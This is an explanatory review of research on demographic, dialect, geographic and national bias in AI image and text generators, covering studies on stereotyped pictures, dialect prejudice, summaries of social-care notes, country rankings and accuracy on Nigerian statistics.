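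The results for OpenAI's models are mixed. Gupta and Brown asked GPT-Image-1 for 20 pictures of each of five jobs, and 80% of its programmers were men, compared with 97–100% in Stable Diffusion. All of its construction workers were still men. In August 2025, Leaver and Srdarov asked ChatGPT, by then running GPT-5, to draw the two Australian houses again. It drew a red-brick suburban home and an outback hut with a fire, though one picture of each is weak evidence.

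Alvero and colleagues made the longest comparison, and their software measurements and human ratings gave different results. The software rated generated faces as more attractive than photographed ones, but the gap shrank by more than half between Midjourney's versions 6 and 8, and by almost half between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2. When 550 Americans rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7, they scored GPT Image 1.5's faces 2.06 points above photographs and GPT Image 2's faces 1.81 points above. For Midjourney, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. The researchers trust the human ratings more as a measure of how attractive people find the faces, so the apparent progress may be an artefact of the software.

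Dai and colleagues tested two recent systems on their stereotype scenes. On a scale from 0 to 5 (most stereotyped), GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. The older Stable Diffusion 3 scored 3.22 and Qwen-Image 3.39. All four drew a white couple when asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom.

The researchers kept only 1,831 of 4,705 scenes, choosing those where Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so the scores don't measure how often any system stereotypes in ordinary use. That selection should have made Qwen-Image look the worst of the four, yet GPT Image 2 scored higher, possibly because it follows prompts more closely and draws clearer scenes, which would make stereotypes easier for the judge to see. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest score, but it returned no picture for 21% of the requests, mostly in scenes about race, religion and profession,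 and nobody can tell how stereotyped the missing pictures would have been.

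## Communities in generated text

Unlike a picture, a story can omit its main character's ethnicity, age and looks. Language models include these details far more often for some groups than for others. Their assessments of people also depend on how those people write or what their names are, and their summaries leave out some people's views and needs.

### Marked description

Linguists call a group "marked" when writers usually name it and "unmarked" when they treat it as the default. For example, American writers often mention that a character is Black but seldom mention that a character is white.

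Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, used this idea to test language models. They collected 2,700 character sketches from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then searched for words significantly more common in one group's sketches than in those of the unmarked groups, which they took to be white people and men. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women only if it stood out in both comparisons.

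The words that distinguished descriptions of white people mostly referred to colouring, such as "blue", "fair" and "blonde". The distinguishing words included "religious" and "headscarf" for Middle Eastern people, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women, and "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. In one GPT-4 description, a white man mentions his sunscreen, while in another an Asian woman's eyes "hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry".

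None of the most distinctive words in the models' sketches was negative, so a filter for insults would not catch them. In an earlier study, Black and white Americans wrote sketches from the same kind of prompt, and theirs contained fewer words from a published list of stereotypes than the models' did. The models used only the flattering words on that list, such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 used the list's words about Black people more often for white characters than for Black ones, which suggests that counting words from a fixed list is a poor way to find stereotypes.

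One objection is that naming a group in a prompt practically requests an answer about that group, and few people write such prompts. The researchers found similar patterns when they asked for stories, a more common use, though those prompts also named a group. "Martial arts" was distinctive of stories about Asians, while the only distinctive words for unmarked groups, apart from explicit labels, were "town" and "shop".

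Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, tested models in a way closer to ordinary use. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 for 594 short stories on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking. A third of the prompts asked for a story "for a person", a third "for a younger adult" and a third "for an older adult". Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then estimated each main character's age.

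When the prompt gave no age, the characters' median age was 30. Only 6% were between 40 and 59, an age group that makes up nearly a third of American adults. Of the 198 characters, 15 were 60 or older, and all of them came from Gemini. Only about a quarter of these stories stated an age, but the median among those was also 30.

Stories about older people were rarely hostile. The paper's title comes from a story in which Margaret wants a new career "despite her age", which praises her but implies that her age is an obstacle. A younger character helped the hero in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while someone of the hero's own age helped in only 8%. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older heroes Arthur.

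Older heroes solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The prompts were also ambiguous, since a story "for an older adult" could mean one for an older reader, which might explain some of the patient lessons in using a phone.

Researchers have studied sex in generated stories for longer. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of stories about animals, cites Lucy and Bamman's finding that GPT-3 described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. Sojib and colleagues cite a finding that when animals of unspecified sex were given one in a story, it was usually male.

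Researchers wrote all these prompts. A user who wrote a page of instructions about the hero would leave the model fewer details to invent, so the stories that ordinary users request may be less skewed.

### Judging people by their dialect

A model can describe a group favorably when asked about it and still describe a writer negatively for using a dialect associated with that group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with pairs of texts that differ only in dialect. One text might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", in African American English, and the other "I am so happy", in Standard American English.

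The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability of next words, including "intelligent" and "lazy". If "lazy" had a 2% probability after the dialect text and 1% after the standard English text, the model would associate the word twice as strongly with the dialect. Neither text mentions race and both mean the same thing, so the difference must come from the dialect. The main set contained 2,019 real tweets with translations into standard English.

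The 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. When defendants were guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard speakers.

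Yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated only positive adjectives with African Americans when the researchers named the group. Tuning on human preferences probably explains the contrast. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that GPT-3 associated with African Americans averaged 0.22, and those of its tuned successor, GPT-3.5, averaged 1.05. For the dialect, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, not a significant change. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common tuning data contains no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

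The researchers tested Appalachian English and text full of errors, and concluded that a general tendency to mark down departures from standard English couldn't adequately explain the results.

Newer models show the same tendency, but to very different degrees. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues gave three models 15 pairs of sentences. They asked each model to pick three adjectives for the writer from a list, then decide whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor.

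| Model | "Lazy", standard English | "Lazy", African American English | "Janitor", standard English | "Janitor", African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers are small, and some pairs differ in more than dialect. For example, "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word. The models also had to choose between two jobs, when a sensible answer would be that nobody could tell.

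In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate each tweet in Hofmann's 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most of the gaps between the ratings of the two versions were small to moderate. The gap for "articulate" was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations in every model, and the gap for "determined" was negligible. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants is also asking it to compare texts side by side, so tests of single texts may understate the problem.

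Telling the models which dialect they were reading often widened the side-by-side gaps further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann, who found that openly naming African Americans produced flattering answers. But Hofmann's test named a race, while theirs named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of Black people without removing bias against how some Black people write. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) offers some support for this reading, since it also found that calling someone a dialect speaker increased bias more than showing the model text in dialect.

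Hofmann and colleagues accept that their tasks, such as sentencing a defendant on the basis of one tweet, are artificial. Routine tasks on real text, such as labelling posts as positive, negative or neutral, are a better guide to ordinary use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on this labelling task, using 17,479 real tweets. The researchers translated each tweet into standard English and then back into African American English. They kept only the cases where a model gave both dialect versions the same label, which removed much of the inconsistency caused by translation. Even then, the standard English version received a different label for 13% of posts with Gemma 3 and 48% with Llama 3.1.

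A changed label isn't necessarily harsher, so this is evidence that dialect affects the result, but not of prejudice. In the same study, when a post began in African American English, most of the models still favored a standard English continuation. This is a clearer case of erasure, because it would replace the writer's voice if they were using the model to finish a message. Gemma 3 was a partial exception and chose the matching dialect 63% of the time.

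Tweets are real language, but their writers weren't talking to a chatbot. None of these studies used records of people's own conversations with a model. Such records would show how often dialect changes the answers people get.

### Names, age and sex

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on generated stories, cites evidence that models link Western names with wealth and Arab names with modesty.

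The largest study of names and age is *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025). It examined nine language models and 1.4 million images from five platforms, including Google and Wikipedia, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). It found that online media represent women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data shows no systematic age difference between working men and women.

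Researchers had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, changing the name to signal a man or a woman. Nature Asia reports that ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the CVs, it rated older men above women. Stanford University (2025) adds that the women's CVs showed less experience, even though ChatGPT had started from the same information for both.

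An age gap of 1.6 years is small, and a real applicant would supply her own dates and jobs. The generated CVs are therefore better evidence of a default than of the help a woman would get with her own CV. The scoring is more worrying, because employers do use software to rank applicants. The two steps could penalise a woman twice, first by making her look less experienced and then by scoring her lower for it.

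### What summaries leave out

A summary can misrepresent a group without containing false statements about it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) uses the term "inclusion bias" for systematically leaving a group out, and "hallucination bias" for inventing statements or attributing them to the wrong group. Readers can't easily detect inclusion bias without the original text.

Social workers in England increasingly use language models to summarise case notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and copied each one with the person's sex swapped. He had four models summarise both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, according to Local Government Lawyer's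 *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*.

When summarising notes, Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to omit or play down similar needs in women. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it called her "independent" despite her limitations. Llama 3 showed no comparable difference, so summarising doesn't inevitably produce this bias. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation.

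This is a stronger test than most of those on stories and dialect, because the notes were real and summarising them is an ordinary use of AI. Swapping the sex is artificial, but it is the only way to compare a man and a woman with identical needs. The study compared wording rather than decisions, so it doesn't show that any woman received less care. But councils allocate care according to need, so differences in wording could have that effect.

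Language models also underrepresent unusual opinions in summaries. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. They asked each person whether most Americans would disagree with their opinion. Various language models then summarised the opinions, and a separate model trained on thousands of human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

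Opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority scored lower in every model. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's main test were about 0.07 apart in overall quality. When the researchers divided the opinions at random instead, the gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002.

Some of that gap may come from how people expressed themselves. Those who felt outnumbered were often unsure what they thought, and hesitant answers are hard to summarise. The researchers therefore also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, even though fewer than a tenth of the people picked out by at least one method were picked out by both. The scores are approximate because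 the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters.

How much space a summary should give a rare opinion is debatable. If a summary matched the population, a view held by 5% of people would get one sentence in twenty, so a ten-sentence summary might reasonably omit it. The omission does little harm if a council wants to know how many residents support a plan, but it may remove the one comment the council needed to learn what could go wrong.

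*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to systems that treat frequency as a sign of importance. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* warns that a speaker may also get less coverage because of when they spoke, as models don't attend equally to every part of a long text. The groups that get less coverage aren't always the ones people expect. An earlier study that paper cites found that older, smaller models favoured left-of-centre opinions when they summarised social media posts.

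### Languages with little text online

African American English has more than 30 million speakers but hardly appears in training data. According to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Developers cause part of the shortage by using automatic filters for low-quality or offensive text, which remove a disproportionate amount of this dialect.

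Training a model on more text in a dialect might not be enough to prevent prejudice against the people who speak it. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at processing African American English but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. A model can evidently learn to process a dialect well and also learn what other people say about its speakers.

Researchers know much less about communities whose language has little text online, such as speakers of many African languages. Cheng and colleagues tested only English and drew on American stereotypes, and the main dialect studies concern English and German. Extending this work to such languages would be slow. A matched-text test in Hausa, for example, would need speakers to write or check hundreds of paired sentences, and a test of generated stories would need a model that writes Hausa well enough for its word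 choices to be meaningful. Without such tests, a good result in English is weak evidence of how the same model treats Hausa speakers.

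## Towns, cities and countries

A generated picture of a town is easier to check than a generated portrait, because residents can compare it with the real town. Researchers who have checked such pictures found that models draw some places without any of their distinctive features, and others with the same feature almost every time.

### A Virginia town and three cities

Kim's team tested Blacksburg alongside Richmond (population 220,000), Virginia Beach (450,000) and Washington, D.C. They based the images on five elements that the city planner Kevin Lynch used to describe how people picture a city: landmarks, districts, paths such as streets, edges such as waterfronts, and nodes such as squares where routes meet.

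The 129 participants rated each picture's realism and how well it captured the place's identity, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 2 to 10. According to ScienceBlog's *Small Towns Are Vanishing From AI's Imagination*, pictures of landmarks averaged 5.0 for Blacksburg and 7.07 for the three cities. The gap largely disappeared for the other four elements. A generic picture can pass for a street in Blacksburg but not for a particular hall on its campus. One picture of Blacksburg also showed what looked like a lake, though the town has none.

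People who had lived in Blacksburg for at least five years gave harsher marks, which complicates the comparison between cities. The team recruited participants largely through Virginia Tech, which is in Blacksburg, so many probably knew that town better than Washington. If familiarity makes people harsher, it may explain part of the gap between 5.0 and 7.07. However, the missing Hokie Stone and the invented lake are errors regardless of who is judging.

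The study tested DALL·E 2, which OpenAI has since retired, so its results don't show how a current product would draw Blacksburg. Some newer models can draw small places. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri, in *AI's Blind Spots* (2025), asked the open models FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for pictures of Boston and of Juneau, Alaska, and judged that both models got both cities right. The Juneau result fits the coverage view. The city has fewer people than Blacksburg, but it is a state capital and a popular stop for cruise ships, so there are presumably plenty of photographs of it online.

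When the prompt was just "USA", the same two models drew a big city that looked nothing like Juneau, although they could draw Juneau when asked.

Kim told WHRO that the loss of local news outlets is part of the problem, because it leaves fewer pictures and stories about rural places online. If he is right, the amount of online material about some towns could shrink even as the models improve.

### The same ten things in 16 countries

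The largest comparison of whole countries is *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), published in February. It tested four open models, FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, by asking for photographs of ten ordinary things in each of 16 countries, including a house, a car, a cooking pot and a shopfront. Each model made 250 pictures of each thing for each country, and the four models made 160,000 in total.

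Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each picture from 1 to 5 for affluence (the wealth the scene suggested) and maintenance (the object's condition). The two ratings can differ a lot. A Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground scored 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, while a dusty sports car in Egypt scored 5 and 2.

India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, averaging 3.53 for affluence and 4.30 for maintenance. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria and paved in 85% of those in the United States. Dense buildings appeared in the background of 57% of the Indian scenes and 17% of the Emirati ones.

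Some of this is defensible if pictures should match reality, since Nigeria is poorer than Japan and has many unpaved roads. GeoDiv doesn't compare the pictures with road or income statistics, so it can't show whether 77% is too high. It does show that none of the models covered the range of wealth within a country. An advertising agency in Lagos that wants a picture of a car on an ordinary city street may need to ask for a paved road.

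The ratings also depend on Gemini, which might itself associate Indian streets with poverty. To check, the researchers asked people from the countries shown to rate a sample of the pictures. The correlation between Gemini's ratings and theirs was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, where 1 means that both put the pictures in the same order. The correlation could be high even if Gemini rated every picture a point too low. The researchers also couldn't recruit raters for Nigeria or Turkey, so the check doesn't cover either country, one of which was among the three that looked poorest. The figures on roads are probably more reliable, because Gemini agreed with human raters on 85% of questions about visible background details.

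### Measuring variety

GeoDiv also measures how much the pictures of a country vary. It treats each visible feature as a question with a list of possible answers, such as which kind of road is in the picture. If p is the share of pictures with a given answer, the entropy H is the sum of −p × ln p over all the answers. Entropy is higher when the answer is harder to predict. The diversity score is then:

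(e^H − 1) ÷ (number of possible answers − 1)

The term e^H is the effective number of answers in use. If there are two possible answers and the pictures split 99 to 1, H is about 0.056 and e^H is about 1.06, so the score is 0.06. With an even split, e^H is 2 and the score is 1.

The score does not depend on which answer is most common. If dirt and paved were the only options, the Nigerian pictures, at 77% dirt, would score 0.71, and the American ones, at 85% paved, would score 0.53. The scores would show that the American roads were less varied but not that one country looked poorer, so an audit also needs the wealth ratings.

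For comparison, the researchers scored GeoDE, a collection of real photographs that people in many countries contributed.

| What varies | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the object | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Background | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Condition of the object | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The real photographs also score far below 1, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault. The gap between the columns is better evidence of flattening.

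Images of rich countries were no more varied than those of poorer ones. Egypt, Colombia, Turkey and Spain were among the most varied countries overall, while India, Japan, the UK and the US were among the least. The overall ranking is an average, so a country can rank high even when one feature barely varies. Egypt ranked first, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 depicted 99% of Egyptian houses as stone.

Newer models tended to produce less varied images. For variety in the appearance of objects, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.51, version 3 Medium 0.45, FLUX.1 0.42 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 0.40. FLUX.1 made nearly everything look new, whatever place the image was supposed to show. This made the gap between rich and poor countries less visible, but FLUX.1 scored only 0.15 for variety in the condition of objects.

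Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, looked for variety within one city. They gave the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times to each of five OpenAI image models, and also to GPT-4o, a chat model that rewrites the prompt and passes it to an image model. They noted which landmark stood in the foreground. With GPT Image 1, it was St. Stephen's Cathedral in 29 of the 30 pictures and another church, the Karlskirche, in the remaining one. Vienna has the reverse of Blacksburg's problem, with one landmark crowding out everything else. One picture put the State Opera behind the cathedral, although nobody could see both from that spot.

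The measure comes from ecologists, who use it to count the effective number of species in a forest. The version that gives most weight to common species is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For GPT Image 1, that is 1 ÷ (0.967² + 0.033²), or about 1.07 landmarks.

A refined version gives a lower count when landmarks are of similar types. It rates the similarity of two landmarks from 0 to 1, based on how closely their types are linked in Wikidata, an open database. An even split between the cathedral and the Karlskirche counts as 1.6 landmarks, and an even split between the cathedral and the opera house counts as 1.67. The two counts are close because the method treats even a church and an opera house as 20% alike, which makes the correction crude.

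The oldest model, DALL·E 2, had the most even mix of landmarks on the simpler measure. However, a third of its pictures showed no landmark that the researchers could identify, so its variety came with poor quality. On the refined measure, the newest model, GPT Image 1.5, did best when common landmarks got the most weight. GPT Image 1 came last on both measures. These rankings are fragile because each model made only 30 pictures of one city. Along with GeoDiv, they suggest that variety doesn't automatically improve as models get better, but they don't show that it always declines.

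The rewritten prompts were more varied than the pictures, so in this case the image models did some of the narrowing themselves.

Liu and colleagues concede that people also associate a city with its most central landmarks. A picture of the cathedral will be enough for a tourist who wants one recognisable image of Vienna. But the city is also adopting generated images to consult the public on planning, and most residents live on streets that look nothing like the cathedral square.

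### Asking a chatbot to rank places

A chatbot can also rank places directly. Kerche and colleagues sent their 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini in pairs, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and the same question with the countries reversed. If the model chose the same country both times, that country gained a point and the other lost one. If the answers differed, neither country's score changed.

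Each question took 38,612 queries to cover 197 countries and territories. The 311 questions ranged from which country has the fastest-growing technology sector to which has "smellier people". The researchers also compared US and Brazilian states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

Asked where people are smarter, the model placed all the high-income countries in the top group and most African countries in the bottom group, with Chad last. Within Brazil, it ranked richer states such as São Paulo far above northern states such as Amazonas, where more of the population is Black, mixed-race or Indigenous. Asked which neighbourhood has more beautiful people, it favoured whiter and wealthier areas in all three cities.

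The results are on a public website where people can look up their own city. Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* reports the results for Chicago, which ranked fifth among 91 US cities for food, in the bottom ten for friendliness, and as less smelly than only 12 others.

Kerche and his co-authors sort the causes into five types.

| Type of bias | Proposed cause | Example |
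|---|---|---|
| Availability | Little text about a place is easy to collect | France ranks first for bread, and sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite its own baking traditions |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often appear together | Rich countries rank as "smarter" |
| Averaging | Many sources shrink to one widely shared idea | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | Mild clichés pass through safety training | Costa Rica has the best "vibes" and North Korea the worst |
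| Proxy | Something measurable stands in for a vague quality | The US and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because their venture capital is well documented |

The types are reasonable hypotheses that the study doesn't test. The researchers call their discussion interpretive and leave statistical comparison for later work. The types can also explain almost any ranking. The researchers attribute Western Sahara's last place for musicians to a shortage of online material, but they give the same reason for Nigeria's high ranking, saying that a few famous names stand out when there is little else. A proper test would be to predict the rankings from the amount and kind of text about each country before looking at the results.

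### Whether forced answers create the result

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling Axios that forced-choice prompts and older models don't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. Each query in the study did come with a hidden instruction that included "You have to pick one", so a model had to name a country even when it had no real basis for an answer, such as when asked which country has smarter people.

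Some evidence supports OpenAI. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined a claim that language models value lives in some countries more than lives in others. When GPT-4o could choose a neutral midpoint on a five-point scale, it valued the lives equally. It ranked the countries only when the researchers removed the midpoint.

Models also differ in how readily they choose. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models in 2024 on 100 questions with no good answer, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK. GPT-3.5 made a choice 95 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. What the paper calls a bias score measures how often a model chooses rather than whether it favours any region, because a model that chose at random every time would get the worst possible score.

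Kerche and his co-authors also found that the rankings weren't fully coherent. A model might choose country A over B and B over C, but C over A. This suggests that its answers don't come from a settled ranking.

Yet forced choice can't be the whole explanation. Ties and refusals together made up only about 16% of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons between countries. Its two answers about each pair would have disagreed half the time if it had answered at random, and every time if it had always chosen the country named first. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which studied bias about social groups, found that when models had a neutral option but still made a choice, their preferences rarely shifted by more than five percentage points.

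Open questions are a better test because they don't force the model to choose an answer. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 factual questions in 12 languages without naming a country. One question was about the legal drinking age. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all much newer than GPT-4o-mini. In languages other than English, 50% of the responses gave the American answer, which would have been correct 26% of the time because other countries sometimes have the same rule.

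About 17.5% of responses gave the correct local answer but needlessly added the American one, while 6.5% gave only the American one. Among countries that share a language, the larger ones were usually better represented. In Spanish, answers for Spain and Mexico appeared too often, and those for Honduras and Bolivia appeared too rarely.

The bias towards rich and well-documented places therefore appears in newer models and without forced choices, though forced choices probably exaggerate how often users would encounter it. *The silicon gaze* is good evidence of the associations in one small model from 2024, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT tells people who ask about Chad.

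### Countries in the Security Council

Questions about smarter people have no correct answer to compare a model's answers with. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, October 2026) therefore uses the United Nations Security Council, where every vote is on record. The benchmark uses 722 Council records and covers the five permanent members, which can each veto a resolution. The paper defines bias as a gap between how a country behaves and how a model portrays it, which is a form of the matching standard.

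The researchers' most convincing test used 66 draft resolutions that failed. Each model voted as the representative of each country, and they compared its votes with the real ones. If a country had voted against a resolution and the model voted for it, the country's score rose by 1, and the reverse error lowered it by 1. Mistakes involving an abstention counted for half a point. A positive total means the model portrayed the country as more supportive of resolutions than it was.

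| Country | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |

All four models portrayed the three Western members as more supportive than their records justify. Only GPT-4o-mini portrayed China and Russia as much more hostile than they were. An analyst who used it to predict a vote would overestimate support from the Western members and underestimate support from China and Russia.

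Choi and colleagues report the same broad split across all five tests, but the other tests are weaker. Two of them have models rank UN members, for example by their contribution to human rights, and compare the answers with a ranking based on UN votes. The researchers' formula ranks China first on human rights and on five of the other six topics. A model that ranks China lower counts as biased against it, though a reader could reasonably think a country's human rights record involves more than its UN votes.

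Another test took resolutions that had passed, told each model that a veto had blocked them, and asked which country was responsible. Three models mostly named Russia, but GPT-4o-mini named the United States more often. The researchers count every answer as bias because no country had vetoed the resolutions. But the models had to name a country, and Russia is a sensible guess given its long history of vetoes. The fifth test, on the wording of headlines, found only small differences.

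For ten non-permanent members, the models again predicted slightly more support than the real votes showed, but with no difference between friendly and hostile countries. The harsher treatment may therefore be specific to rivalries between major powers.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to the tuning that follows the main training, though its multiple-choice questions may have missed biases in the untuned models. Using open questions, Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that tuned models leaned more towards American answers than the untuned versions did.

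### Invented destinations and altered homes

Some travellers have acted on AI recommendations of places that don't exist. Two hikers in Peru paid about $160 to reach the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which an AI system had recommended, before a local guide told them there was no such place. ChinaTechNews' *Bad travel advice from AI* (2026) retells this account, which the guide gave to the BBC. The route would have taken them to about 4,000 metres with no oxygen supply and no phone signal.

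*What is behind the rise in fake tourist attractions* (Corry, 2026) lists other fakes, including hot springs in Tasmania that AI invented and a Christmas market advertised at Buckingham Palace. It also includes a mock Greek amphitheatre in Italy that charged visitors $46, so this kind of deception can happen without AI.

How often this happens is unclear. Greetwell, a travel concierge company, surveyed travellers who use AI and found that one in six had received a recommendation for a place, tour or activity that wasn't real, according to KVIA's *Survey* (2026). Greetwell sells travel help, so it benefits from doubts about chatbots. Its survey could also miss people who never checked a suggestion, and it doesn't measure how many people made wasted journeys.

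One invented canyon doesn't show bias, and none of these reports compares regions. If models invent more attractions in poorly documented regions, as research on rare subjects would suggest, travellers there would be at greater risk.

Altered photographs can show buyers an improved version of a real home. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 723 has required estate agents who advertise a home with digitally altered pictures to say so and to give buyers access to the originals. The law covers changes such as added furniture, new paint or a different view from the window, but not routine adjustments such as cropping or brightness.

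The EU's labelling rule would presumably also cover realistic generated pictures of homes and tourist sites. A label would help less when someone asks a chatbot where to hike, because that person already knows a machine wrote the answer. A travel company could not apply California's remedy of showing the original photograph to a picture of the Sacred Canyon of Humantay, because no original exists.

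## Whether wrong financial and official figures are bias or ordinary error

An official statistic or a company's revenue has a right answer, unlike a ranking of countries by how smart their people are, so researchers can count a model's mistakes. The mistakes are evidence of bias only if they are much more common for some countries, companies or people than for others, or if the wrong figures are mostly too high or mostly too low. Most studies test only whether mistakes are more common for some groups. They mark answers right or wrong without recording whether the wrong ones were too high or too low, so they could miss a tendency to err in one direction.

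### Nigerian, British and American statistics

A model might get Nigeria's fertility rate wrong because it handles questions in Yorùbá badly, or because it never learned the figure in any language. Afolabi and colleagues designed NaijaFacts, published in November 2026, to separate these causes. Speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, and translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US in all five languages, collecting 1,500 answers from each of eight models. The table shows the average share of right answers.

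| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 18% | 45% | 44% |
| Hausa | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Igbo | 13% | 34% | 34% |
| Yorùbá | 11% | 28% | 27% |

The strongest models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In English, they got 66–79% of the British and American questions right but only 28–29% of the Nigerian ones. No model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. Claude Opus 5 marked all the models' answers, including its own, but most of the answers are single numbers, so marking them took little judgment.

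Language explains little of Nigeria's low score. The models' accuracy on Nigerian questions was 9 percentage points lower in Yorùbá than in English. In English, their accuracy was about 30 points lower on Nigerian statistics than on British or American ones. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than two points. Answering in English should have helped a lot if the models had learned the figures and merely struggled to state them in Yorùbá.

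The researchers argue that online prominence doesn't explain the gap either. The US is far more prominent online than the UK, yet the models' scores for the two countries differed by at most one point. This argument is weak, because the UK is already so well documented that more material might make no difference. Their second dataset offers better evidence. They asked Claude Opus 5 between 118 and 125 questions in English about each of the 54 African countries, with the same mix of subjects for each. The model got 53% right for Guinea and 36% for Nigeria, which has many times more people and presumably far more written about it.

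Across those 54 countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. Testing a chatbot only on capitals, leaders and landmarks would therefore miss this weakness. The lower score on statistics is not in itself evidence of bias against Africa, because accuracy in the research on US counties also fell, from 57% on narrative questions to under 16% on numerical ones. The evidence of bias is the gap between Nigeria and the other two countries on matched questions.

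Afolabi and colleagues attribute that gap to Nigeria's figures being in PDF tables rather than prose. British and American statisticians publish tables too, so tables alone don't explain it. Newspapers, textbooks and websites probably repeat British and American figures in ordinary sentences much more often than Nigerian ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

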